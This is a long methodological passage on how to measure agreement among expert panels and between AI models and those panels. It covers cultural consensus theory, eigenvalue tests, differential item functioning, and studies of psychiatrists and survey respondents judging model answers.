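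They tried the method on four million judgments that raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur had made separately about facial expressions in videos.

| Label and cities | Inside each city | Between cities | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

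The adjusted figure for awe suggests that the two cities saw it fairly similarly, and that the 0.08 reflects how little raters within each city agreed among themselves rather than a cultural clash. Raters within each city agreed reasonably well about contentment, but the two cities' ideas of it had nothing in common, which is the pattern we should expect from two moral traditions in real conflict. The adjustment becomes unreliable when agreement within a group is as low as 0.12, because a small error in the denominator then changes the result a great deal.

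*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides a group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Among 104 US raters who judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe, Latine raters scored 1.14. Asian women scored 0.54, so they agreed considerably more with outsiders than with one another, and treating them as having a single viewpoint would have been a mistake.

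Prabhakaran and colleagues check such a ratio against chance by shuffling the demographic labels among the raters many times and recalculating the ratio each time. The hospital could do the same with its 20 experts. If the real Catholic, Sunni and Sikh panels agree among themselves no more than randomly assembled ones do, tradition doesn't explain who disagrees with whom.

### Stricter, or different?

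The model and group B disagree on 30 cases. In 25 of them the model condemns an act that B permits, and in five it permits an act that B condemns. If neither were stricter, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven as about three in 10,000. The model is almost certainly stricter than B. Its disagreements with A split five to five, which gives no sign that it is stricter than A.

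The test ignores the matches, so it has little power when there are few disagreements. Five disagreements would all go the same way by chance one time in 16. The test also assumes that the cases are independent, so five versions of the neighbour's loan should count as one case.

*The Culture Within* contains a real example of one-sided disagreement. Two models judged whether chatbots' advice fitted a country's documented customs, and three people checked a sample. One model agreed fairly well with the people (kappa 0.72), but the published percentages imply that it was stricter than they were in 13 of 15 disagreements. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about seven times in 1,000. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because all three people labelled some of the same replies and those replies count three times.

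McNemar's test can't show whether the model only uses a different threshold from B or ranks the cases differently. Evaluators need a score for each case to tell these apart. If the model returns only verdicts, the share of repeat runs in which it returns "wrong" is a rough substitute. Suppose the model scores each act from 0 to 100 for wrongness and condemns the 60 that score above 50. Raising the threshold until it condemns only 40, as B does, reverses its verdict on the 20 lowest-scoring of those 60.

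- **A difference in strictness.** B permits all 20 of those acts. The model gains 20 matches and now agrees with B on 90 cases, with a kappa of 0.79.
- **A difference in ranking.** The 25 acts that B permits are scattered evenly over the model's 60, so only about eight of them are among the 20. The model gains eight matches and loses 12. It now agrees with B on 66 cases, with a kappa of 0.29.

Both versions start from the same 25-to-5 split, but a new threshold can fix only the first. In the second, the model might rate charging interest as worse than breaking a promise to a parent, while B ranks them the other way around. Changing the threshold doesn't change the model's ranking.

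Real data often mix the two. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared three models with nearly 700 annotators who had marked whether texts expressed moral values such as care or loyalty. Instead of taking the majority's label as correct, they estimated the most probable label from everyone's answers, giving more weight to annotators who seemed reliable. By that standard, the models missed 19% of the moral content and the average annotator missed 53%, but the models had a higher false-alarm rate (16% against 10%). The models evidently had a lower threshold for calling something moral, but that can't be the whole explanation, because lowering the threshold should only trade misses for false alarms, and the models' two error rates together were much smaller than the annotators'.

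A group can also agree with a standard about which cases are harmful but differ from it on degrees of harm. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of harm in AI-generated images, from 0 to 4, with the safe or unsafe labels that trained raters had given the same images according to written guidelines. East Asian and Latinx raters separated the unsafe images from the safe ones about as well as other groups did, but their intermediate scores were less informative. For example, the trained raters were not reliably more likely to have labeled an image unsafe if East Asian raters gave it a 3 rather than a 1.

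A common remedy is to add a constant to each group's scores or rescale them, but Mishra and colleagues warn that real differences between judges are often too complicated for these adjustments. The result also depends on whose judgment serves as the standard. When they used the other crowd raters as the standard instead of the guidelines, Black raters diverged from it most, on both the broad division and the finer grades. Neither standard was neutral, and the comparison can't show which group graded harm better.

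### What recalibration costs the other group

In the earlier case where a new threshold works, it raises the model's matches with B from 70 to 90 by reversing the verdict on 20 acts the model used to condemn. Group A condemned at least 15 of those 20, since it permitted only five of the 60 acts the model originally condemned. The model's matches with A therefore fall by 10 to 20, and its kappa with A falls from 0.79 to between 0.42 and 0.62.

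Two thresholds would serve both groups if the question indicated whose standard the user wanted, for example by naming the tradition. When the question doesn't indicate a standard, the model has to use one threshold, and whoever sets it decides which group gets the worse fit. Evaluators who recalibrate a model should publish every group's score before and after. They should also choose the threshold on one half of the cases and test it on the other half, because testing it on the cases used to choose it would overstate the model's agreement with the experts.

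### Three psychiatrists, 360 replies

These comparisons assume that the experts on each panel agree with one another enough to serve as a standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on mental health experts. They wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists practised using the scoring rubric together for 90 minutes. Each then independently rated all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

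| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
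| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The ICC across all factors was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the replies. The guidelines that Jafari and colleagues use class any ICC below 0.40 as poor. Psychiatrist A also tended to score replies higher than C did, giving the higher score in 52% of comparisons and the lower score in 15%.

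Disagreement was high on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. Ratings of replies about suicidal thoughts differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues report that this gap is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.02), although choosing two widely separated categories from ten makes a low *p*-value easier to get. They also describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics, but by their figures, replies about hallucinations were very slightly more divisive.

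In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different clinical outlook. Psychiatrist A put safety first, asking whether a reply could hurt someone, and was generous to any reply that passed this test. B cared most about whether a reply would keep a person engaged and lead them to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made someone close the chat. C emphasised cultural context. A model can't know who a user is or what help is available to them, so C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, whereas A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy.

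This explains the −0.203 on boundaries better than opposite rankings would. Jafari and colleagues write that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. They cite the fact that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4. But C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, or 92%, so C scored the replies A gave a 4 much like all the others. A large gap in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. Lowering A's scores by 1.7 points would bring the two averages together, but it couldn't recover C's ranking of the replies, because C gave nearly all of them the same score.

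C gave the highest harm scores of the three, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that C saw the most danger. This contradicts their printed rubric, which defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, C thought the replies were safer than the other two did, and was strict about disclaimers and empathy but lenient about harm.

The panel's average matched nobody's judgment. On boundaries, the three means average 3.16, and on the rubric a 3 means a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still slightly too directive. But A typically saw a clear statement of the model's role (a 4), while C typically saw no disclaimer (a 2). C's standard also has little effect on the averaged ranking, because C gave almost every reply the same score. The order depends mostly on A and B, so a developer who trained a model to raise the average would learn little about the explicit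 reminder that C wanted. Averaging raised the ICC to between 0.223 and 0.556, but that only means the average is more repeatable than one person's rating. Whether a compromise that no expert holds could still be morally fair is a separate question.

Three psychiatrists are enough to show that qualified experts can disagree this much, which is all that Jafari and colleagues claim, but too few to establish how common such disagreement is. All three trained in the United States, and each outlook has only one representative, so we can't separate the effect of the outlook from that person's habits. No one rated the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency. A thoughtful person can easily give a coherent reason for an inconsistent rating in an interview. Having each psychiatrist rate 40 of the replies again a month later would have helped to measure this inconsistency,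 and adding a second psychiatrist with each outlook would have shown whether people who share an outlook give similar ratings.

Even so, these experts shared a profession, a country and a rubric, and evaluators can't assume that seven jurists or seven theologians will agree more closely. Evaluators have to measure this ceiling on agreement before they interpret the model's score. The average reply would have scored 3.8 out of 5 on boundaries with A as the only judge, and 2.1 with C.

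## Testing whether the experts share one set of answers

Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores produced a standard that none of them held. The same could happen with seven jurists or seven theologians. Before comparing a model with "the panel", evaluators need to find out whether the panel has an answer key, a set of answers that its members share even though each gets some wrong.

An anthropologist new to a village knows neither the right answers to questions about local custom nor which villagers know them. Cultural consensus theory estimates both from the pattern of agreement among the villagers' answers. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) compares this to working out the answers to a test while grading the people who took it.

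### How agreement reveals an answer key

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, built the theory on three assumptions:

- One answer key applies to everyone questioned.
- People answer independently. They agree because they know the key or happen to make the same guess, not because they conferred.
- The questions are equally hard, so a person knows about the same share of any batch of them.

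That share is the person's competence. Someone with a competence of 0.7 knows 70 of 100 yes-or-no answers, guesses half of the other 30 correctly and scores 85. Two people with competences *D*₁ and *D*₂ both know the answer to a share *D*₁ × *D*₂ of the questions, and they agree by luck on half of the rest. If they match on a share *m* of all the questions, then

2*m* − 1 = *D*₁ × *D*₂

One such equation has two unknowns, but three people give three equations with three unknowns, which can be solved. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Among three of these students, the first and second gave the same answer to 27 questions, the first and third to 25, and the second and third to 34. The formula turns these counts into 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. The square of the first student's competence is therefore 0.35 × 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.125, so the competence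 is 0.35. The same steps give 0.99 for the second student and 0.71 for the third.

The three students scored 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80 when marked against the real answers and corrected for guessing. The estimates are fairly close to these scores for a method that doesn't use the real answers. Across all 41 students, estimated competence and actual score had a correlation of 0.93.

The estimated answer key is a weighted vote in which more competent experts count for more. If an expert with a competence of 0.8 answers "true" and one with 0.2 answers "false", the probability that the correct answer is "true" is 0.86. It would take six of the weaker experts to outvote the stronger one.

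### One key or two

Suppose four Sunni jurists and four Catholic theologians judge the same cases, and evaluators put the correlation between every pair of experts into an eight-by-eight table. Any two jurists correlate at 0.6, as do any two theologians, but a jurist and a theologian correlate at only 0.1. If the experts condemn about half of the acts, the correlation equals 2*m* − 1, where *m* is the share of cases on which two experts agree, so a correlation of 0.6 means they agree on 80% of cases.

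Each of the table's eigenvalues measures how much of the variation in the experts' answers a single pattern accounts for, so together they show how many separate patterns the table contains. With eight experts, the eigenvalues add up to 8. If all the experts gave identical answers, the first eigenvalue would be 8 and the rest 0. If their answers were unrelated, all eight would be 1.

Every row of this table has the same total, and that total is the largest eigenvalue, 1 + 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 = 3.2. It measures what all eight experts have in common. The second eigenvalue measures the split between the jurists and the theologians, so each expert's four correlations with the other tradition are subtracted, giving 1 + 3 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 = 2.4. The other six eigenvalues are 0.4 each. The experts have two answer keys, because the split between the traditions accounts for nearly as much of the variation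 as their common ground (a ratio of 1.3).

If jurists and theologians correlate at 0.5 instead, the top two eigenvalues are 4.8 and 0.8. Their ratio is 6, so one key describes the experts' answers fairly well.

A low ratio can also mean that there is no key at all. Romney and colleagues analysed answers from an urban community in Guatemala about 27 diseases. The first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation in answers about which diseases are contagious, and the second for 8%. The figures were 23% and 20% for which diseases need "hot" or "cold" medicine, a traditional distinction in the region. The researchers found no common pattern even among the 12 people who seemed to share a view on this second question, so the close figures did not reflect two keys. Evaluators should therefore repeat the test within each tradition. The four jurists alone have eigenvalues of 2.8 and 0.4, a ratio of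 7, so they have a key of their own.

### Estimating several keys

In 2012, Royce Anders and William Batchelder extended the theory to allow several answer keys for yes-or-no questions. Their method sorts people into groups and estimates a key for each group, without prior information about who belongs to which group. In *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (2015), they did the same for graded answers such as "discouraged" and "forbidden".

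In *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) prove that, for numerical scores, the correlation between two people is the product of three numbers: each person's correlation with their own key, and the correlation between the two keys. In the eight-expert example, each expert correlates with their own tradition's key at √0.6, or 0.77. Experts from different traditions correlate at 0.1, so the two keys correlate at 0.1/0.6 = 0.17. On evenly balanced yes-or-no cases, the two keys give different verdicts 42% of the time.

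This version also allows for people who use the scale differently. Someone who scores every act a point more harshly than the others doesn't get a lower competence estimate for it, which helps with a panel like the psychiatrists. The evaluator has to specify the number of keys before each fit, so they try one, two and three and check which version reproduces the eigenvalues in the real data. The model also assumes that each person follows only one key, which is a poor fit for a jurist who trained in two schools.

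*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes groups with incompatible answer keys as having several "ground truths". A validation would therefore score the model against each key separately, because a merged key would not represent any group's views.

### The rule of three

The usual rule is that a first eigenvalue more than three times the second indicates a single answer key. Romney and colleagues required only that it be "several times" as large, and that everyone's competence be positive. Their general-knowledge test easily passed, with eigenvalues of 13.95 and 2.71. Later researchers adopted the threshold of three as a convention, and it does not follow from the theory.

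The eight-expert example shows how much disagreement the rule tolerates.

| Correlation between traditions | Top two eigenvalues | Ratio | Cases on which the keys differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 and 0.8 | 6 | 8% |
| 0.35 | 4.2 and 1.4 | 3 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 3.2 and 2.4 | 1.3 | 42% |
| −0.6 | 5.2 and 0.4 | 13 | 100% |

Two traditions can disagree on a fifth of the cases and still reach a ratio of three. An evaluator can therefore make almost any two traditions appear to share one set of answers by adding enough everyday cases, such as stealing from a friend. Running the test separately on the contested cases avoids this.

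The last row of the table describes traditions that give opposite verdicts on every case. The ratio is 13 because a single pattern accounts for nearly all the agreement and disagreement among the experts, but the jurists have positive scores on that pattern and the theologians have negative ones. An evaluator who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the experts all agree, so evaluators also have to check the signs of the scores.

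The ratio also depends on the values used on the table's diagonal, which compares each expert with themselves. These are normally ones, but some methods replace them with an estimate of how much of each expert's variation comes from the shared key. Using 0.6 instead raises the ratio in the table's top row from 6 to 11 for the same set of answers.

A study of childbirth in rural Bangladesh shows why a small share of differing answers can matter. For *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) asked lay women, traditional birth attendants and medically trained attendants 234 yes-or-no questions about bleeding after birth. The lay women and traditional attendants together had a ratio of 5.5, well above three. The trained attendants differed significantly from the traditional ones on only 15 questions, or 6%. A difference of that size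 would leave the ratio in the eight-expert example at about 7.

A woman's life could depend on the answers to some of those 15 questions. Of the traditional attendants, 78% named malevolent spirits as a cause of life-threatening bleeding, while none of the trained attendants did. Of the trained attendants, 93% said that a retained placenta causes forceful bleeding, compared with 32% of the traditional ones. The study probably missed other differences because it included only 14 trained attendants and used a very strict significance threshold. Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008), in *When there is more than one answer key*, had identified two answer keys in the same area, one for each kind of attendant.

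Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, offer an alternative to the ratio. They measure how much better the estimated answer key and competences predict people's answers than guessing would. This measure is easier to interpret than the ratio, and evaluators can calculate it with one key and then with two. If adding the second key greatly improves the predictions for the theologians, the theologians need their own key.

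### Placing the model among the experts

Once evaluators have identified the experts' sets of answers, they can add the model as a ninth judge. Suppose the jurists' answers correlate with the theologians' at 0.1, as before, and the model's answers correlate at 0.5 with each jurist's and 0.1 with each theologian's.

Each eigenvalue corresponds to a pattern, and a judge's loading on that pattern is the correlation between the judge's answers and the pattern. All eight experts have a loading of 0.63 on the common pattern. On the pattern that divides the traditions, the jurists' loadings are 0.55 and the theologians' are −0.55. The model's loading is 0.47 on the common pattern and 0.37 on the dividing one, so its answers are clearly closer to the jurists' key.

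Dividing 0.5 by 0.77 gives a correlation of 0.65 between the model and the jurists' key, compared with 0.77 for a typical jurist. On balanced yes-or-no cases, the model would match the key about 82% of the time and a typical jurist about 89%.

A model that correlates at 0.3 with all eight experts would load at 0.47 on the common pattern and zero on the one that divides them. It may be blending the two answer keys, or following the jurists on money and the theologians on medicine. Repeating the analysis by topic would show which. Evaluators can also enter the model twice, once with its answers to neutral questions and once with its answers to questions that name Sunni law, to measure how far its answers shift towards those of the jurists.

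Researchers should calculate the patterns from the experts' answers alone and only then add the model. If they put ten similar chatbots into the table with eight experts, the chatbots would be the largest group, and the first eigenvalue could mostly reflect the similarity among the chatbots.

### Ten models and the public in ten countries

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They asked each model how someone from a given country would answer 146 questions from the World Values Survey. They did this for ten countries, five of which they call single-culture because they have little ethnic diversity, such as Japan and Greece, and five of which are more diverse, such as Malaysia and Peru. Each model received six prompts, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

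They then estimated one answer key from the models and another from the people surveyed, and counted how often the two keys had the same answer. They also compared how strongly the members of each group agreed, measured by how much of the group's variation the first pattern accounted for. They describe three ways models went wrong, shown in the first three rows below.

| Pattern | Subject | Questions on which the keys matched | Agreement among models |
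|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus inflation | Corruption | 80–88% | Stronger than among people |
| Consensus gap | Happiness and well-being (single-culture countries) | 36% | Weaker |
| Heterogeneity gap | Science and technology | 36–48% | Stronger |
| Not assigned to a pattern | Ethics | 34–50% | Weaker |

A heterogeneity gap is the most misleading of these for an evaluator because the models agree with one another on answers that the country's people don't give. The gap in ethics looks more like a consensus gap. The models' answer key matched the human one on 34% of questions in the diverse countries and 50% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The models also agreed among themselves less than people did.

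The 34–50% somewhat understates how close the two keys are, because Pothugunta and Lalor round both to the nearest whole answer and count only exact matches. The survey's questions about contested moral acts use a ten-point scale, so a 4 against a 5 counts as a complete miss, whereas its questions about corruption offer only four answers. This may also be why a version of Qwen 2.5 had one of the highest competence scores in ethics, since a model that always answers one point too high can follow the human pattern perfectly without ever matching the key.

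The published formula for competence scores uses the size of each respondent's loading but drops the sign, so someone who consistently contradicts the answer key gets as high a score as someone who consistently follows it. In the last row of the eight-expert table, jurists and theologians would all appear highly competent in a culture they don't share. The 60 sets of answers also aren't independent, because each model supplied six of them. This probably makes the models' agreement look stronger than it is, so their weak agreement on ethics is even more notable.

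The study surveyed members of the public by country rather than experts from different moral traditions, so it is evidence about whether models can report what a population believes, not what a tradition teaches.

### Simulated panels agree too well

In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran the eigenvalue test on simulated people. Their method adjusts a model's answers to suit a given country. They used averages from the World Values Survey to write four personas for each country: one young, one middle-aged, one older and one representing the whole population. A model answered 310 dilemmas about unavoidable car crashes as each persona.

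The median ratio across 20 countries was 23.3 with one version of Qwen 2.5 and 22.2 with another, and every country passed the rule of three. On average, the four personas disagreed on only 9–11% of the dilemmas. Dao-Sy and colleagues take this as a sign that each panel shares one coherent view and isn't a set of unrelated caricatures.

That is true, but such a high ratio should worry anyone who hopes to use simulated experts. Four human experts who correlate at 0.6 have a ratio of 7. To reach the personas' ratio of 23, they would have to correlate at about 0.85. The personas correlate this strongly because they are one model answering four nearly identical prompts. Apart from the age label, the four American personas differ only in how proud they are of their country and how strictly they judge contested moral acts. The other eight descriptions are identical.

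Cultural consensus theory can infer knowledge from agreement only if people answer independently. If one person fills in four questionnaires, the eigenvalue ratio will be very large whether or not the answers are right. In this study, the ratio mostly shows that the model answers consistently.

Dao-Sy and colleagues' own checks suggest that the panels contain little information specific to each country. When the researchers gave the smaller model personas from a randomly chosen other country, its average distance from the real preferences rose only from 0.356 to 0.357. With the larger model, it rose from 0.395 to 0.412. The right personas did better than the random ones in 11 of 20 countries for the smaller model and 12 for the larger. The researchers also compared each country's adjusted answers with the preferences of randomly chosen other countries, and the answers were no closer to their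 own country's preferences than to the others'. They acknowledge that the evidence doesn't show that each profile accurately represents its country.

An evaluator who builds a panel of simulated Maliki jurists can expect a similarly impressive ratio. That ratio would not reveal models' errors about non-Western values, because every simulated jurist would make the same errors.

### Small panels, minority schools and shared mistakes

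Real panels are small, but a small panel can still establish most of the key. Romney and colleagues calculated how many people it takes to settle yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence. If average competence is 0.7, seven people can settle at least 90% of the questions and nine can settle 95%. If it is 0.5, settling 95% takes 23 people. The hospital's panels of six or seven are therefore large enough for most questions, if each panel really has one key.

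Testing that condition is harder. With 48 cases, a true correlation of 0.1 between two experts could easily come out anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4, and this noise carries over to the eigenvalues. Evaluators can redraw the cases at random, as they did for kappa, and see how often the ratio crosses three. If it does in half of the redraws, the panel's data can't show whether there is one answer key or two.

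The test can also miss a minority school within a tradition. Suppose six of seven jurists forbid ordinary bank interest, and their answers to a set of finance questions correlate with one another at 0.6. The seventh follows the minority view that permits it, and his answers correlate with the others' at 0.1. The ratio is 4.1, so the panel passes. The seventh jurist gets a competence of 0.13, the same score as someone who was mostly guessing. The others get 0.77, and each has about eight times his weight in the key.

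Adding a second jurist from the minority school, whose answers correlate with the first jurist's at 0.6, lowers the ratio to 2.6, and the panel no longer passes. This is a good reason to invite at least two people from every school the organisers know about. The organisers should also talk to any expert with a low score before dismissing the answers as errors.

A panel that shares one answer key can still be wrong. In the general-knowledge test, the method recovered the correct answer to 39 of 40 questions from the 41 students. The exception was whether the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students answered "true", so the estimated key was wrong. Seven jurists who studied under the same teacher could all repeat that teacher's mistake, which would raise their competence scores. Checking the sources that the experts cite can expose such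 an error when measuring their agreement can't. If six jurists forbid a contract from memory and the seventh permits it with a page reference to the school's standard manual, someone should look up the page before accepting the majority's answer as the key.

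## Finding the questions that work differently across groups

Two panels can have separate answer keys because they disagree on almost every case or on only a handful. Kappa and the eigenvalue ratio summarise the whole set, so evaluators need another method to find which cases the panels disagree on.

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people from two groups who are alike on the trait the test measures still tend to answer it differently. The trait is mathematical ability on a maths test, and for a set of moral cases it could be overall strictness, meaning how readily someone condemns acts.

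A difference in group averages doesn't by itself show DIF. Suppose that in both groups, lenient people condemn an act 30% of the time and strict people 80%. If 80% of group A is strict but only 20% of group B is, A will condemn the act 70% of the time and B 40%. The whole gap comes from A having more strict members, and the question works the same way in both groups. In their review *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) call this kind of gap "impact".

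Equal averages can also hide differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose 75% of group A's members are strict, compared with 25% of group B's. On a question about gambling, A's lenient members condemn the act 20% of the time and its strict members 60%. In B, lenient members condemn it 40% of the time and strict members 80%. Both groups average 50%, yet at either level of strictness, a member of B is 20 percentage points more likely to condemn gambling.

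### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

The standard way to find questions that work differently across groups is a method that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised for medical statistics in 1959. Test-makers adopted it in the 1980s. Evaluators match respondents on the trait being measured, compare the two groups' answers to a question at each level of that trait, and then combine the comparisons. For moral cases, they can match people on strictness, measured by how many of the other acts each person condemns.

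Here 200 people judge one act, with 50 from each group at each of two levels.

| Strictness | A condemns | A permits | B condemns | B permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| High | 45 | 5 | 35 | 15 |

At the low level, A's odds of condemning the act are 30 to 20, or 1.5, and B's are 15 to 35, or 0.43. The odds ratio is 3.5. At the high level, A's odds are 9 and B's are 2.33, and the ratio is 3.9.

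To combine the levels, evaluators multiply A's condemnations by B's permissions at each level, divide by the number of people there, and add the results: 30 × 35/100 + 45 × 15/100 = 17.25. They do the same with A's permissions and B's condemnations: 20 × 15/100 + 5 × 35/100 = 4.75. The combined odds ratio is 17.25/4.75, or about 3.6, which means that among equally strict people, the odds of condemning this act are about 3.6 times as high for a member of A as for a member of B.

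The testing industry usually converts this odds ratio to the delta scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives about −3.0. The minus sign means that A, the reference group, is more likely to condemn. By convention, a magnitude below 1 is negligible, 1 to 1.5 is moderate, and above 1.5 is large. At 1.5, if members of one group have a 50% chance of condemning an act, equally strict members of the other have a 35% chance. The example is well into the large category, but with 200 respondents the 95% interval for the magnitude runs from about 1.5 to 4.6.

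*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) tested these cut-offs on simulated data and kept them. The procedure put 83% of the questions with large DIF in the right category, but only 59% of all questions with DIF. In small samples, it wrongly flagged about 5% of sound questions. Most of these appeared to have large DIF, because only a big difference can reach statistical significance when there are few respondents. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule used by the Educational Testing Service, the American organization that created the delta scale, often missed large DIF even in large samples.

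The procedure also misses DIF that changes direction. Suppose the strict members of the two groups swapped answers, so that 35 of A's and 45 of B's condemned the act. The combined ratio would fall to about 1.3, which counts as negligible, although the question would still work differently at both levels. Looking at each level separately reveals the problem, as does a logistic regression that lets the gap between groups vary with strictness.

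### When DIF is the finding

DIF on a maths test usually suggests a flaw, such as a word problem about cricket that favours children who know the game. A moral question can show DIF because it works as intended. If jurists condemn the neighbour's loan far more often than equally strict theologians do, the difference probably reflects the rule against *riba*. But translating "interest" with a loaded word such as *riba* could produce the same result.

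Evaluators can't tell from the statistic which of these explanations is correct. Wallin and Huang recommend reviewing the question's content and interviewing respondents about how they understood it. Evaluators can also reword a flagged case and ask it again. If the gap disappears, the wording caused it. If the gap remains after two or three rewordings and the experts cite a rule for it, the case should stay in the set.

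### The matching score can mislead

Matching works only if the score used for matching means the same thing in both groups. Wallin and Huang illustrate the danger with five questions. Three work identically in both groups, while on the fourth and fifth one group's log-odds are higher by 0.6 and 0.8. (For someone at 50%, those shifts mean 65% and 69%.)

Suppose these questions are moral cases, and an evaluator wrongly assumes that the fifth works the same way in both groups. The evaluator therefore uses it as the anchor, the question that puts both groups on a common scale. The second group now looks 0.8 stricter overall. The three sound questions appear to have DIF of 0.8 in the opposite direction, the fourth appears to have DIF of 0.2, and the fifth appears to have none. The data fit this account and the correct one equally well.

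One solution is to assume that most questions work the same way across groups and set the scale by the median difference, which is zero in this example. That assumption is reasonable for a maths test with a few bad questions, but less safe for cases chosen because traditions clash over them. Of the hospital's 48 cases, the organisers know of six where Sunni and Catholic teaching conflict, but the 18 that the experts supply could contain several more.

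The best anchors are cases on which opinions vary within each tradition but not much between traditions, such as how bad it is to arrive late for a sick friend. An everyday case that everybody condemns is a poor anchor because it can't separate strict people from lenient ones. The people who vet the wording can nominate good anchors before anyone answers the questions.

A single strictness score may also be too broad, because someone who is strict about money can be relaxed about food. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, which compares 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic on HarmBench, a set of requests that models should refuse. When they matched models on overall tendency to refuse, 13 of 398 requests showed DIF between the developers. When they matched on three narrower scores, for direct requests, requests inside a longer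 scenario and requests for copyrighted text, only one request still did. They caution that matching on a narrower score can hide a real difference between developers. Matching jurists on a score for money questions would have the same defect, because that score would already reflect the rule against *riba*.

### What 10 to 20 experts can show

According to *Small-Sample DIF Estimation Using SIBTEST, Cochran's Z, and Log-Linear Smoothing*, researchers often recommend at least 200 to 250 respondents per group. Expert panels are rarely close to that large. Zwick and Thayer (2002) got promising results in simulations with groups averaging 117 and 40 people, using a version of Mantel-Haenszel that makes the estimate for each question more stable by drawing on information from outside that question. Even a group of 40 is about six times the size of the hospital's panels.

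If six of seven jurists but two of seven theologians condemn an act, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. After a standard correction for comparing the groups on 48 cases, a split would be convincing only if all seven experts in one group condemned the act and none in the other did. Dividing each group by strictness as well would leave three or four experts at each level.

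With small panels, testing groups of related cases can work better. Suppose the set has six cases about loans and 42 others. One jurist condemns five of the loans (83%) and 15 of the others (36%), a difference of 47 points. A theologian condemns one loan (17%) and 13 of the others (31%), a difference of −14 points. Taking this difference for each expert roughly removes the effect of overall strictness. Shuffling the tradition labels among the 14 experts, as in the earlier check on agreement within panels, then shows whether the gap between the panels could be due to chance. Stewart and colleagues similarly simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF to set the cut-off for their small groups, instead of using the usual rule of thumb.

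The organisers could also give the questions to a few hundred ordinary members of each tradition. Their answers can reveal a word that people read differently. The experts can then focus on the five or six flagged cases.

### Levels of measurement invariance

DIF concerns one question at a time. Measurement invariance is the corresponding property of a whole set of questions, which has it if the set measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. The usual model of a questionnaire is

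answer = intercept + loading × trait + random error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept is the answer someone at zero on the trait would give. A difference in intercepts between groups resembles DIF that favours one group at every level of the trait, and a difference in loadings resembles DIF that varies with the trait.

| Level | What has to be the same in every group | What evaluators can then compare |
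|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which trait | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships, such as how closely purity goes with religiosity |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Group averages |
| Strict | Also the amount of random error | How precisely the questions measure each group |

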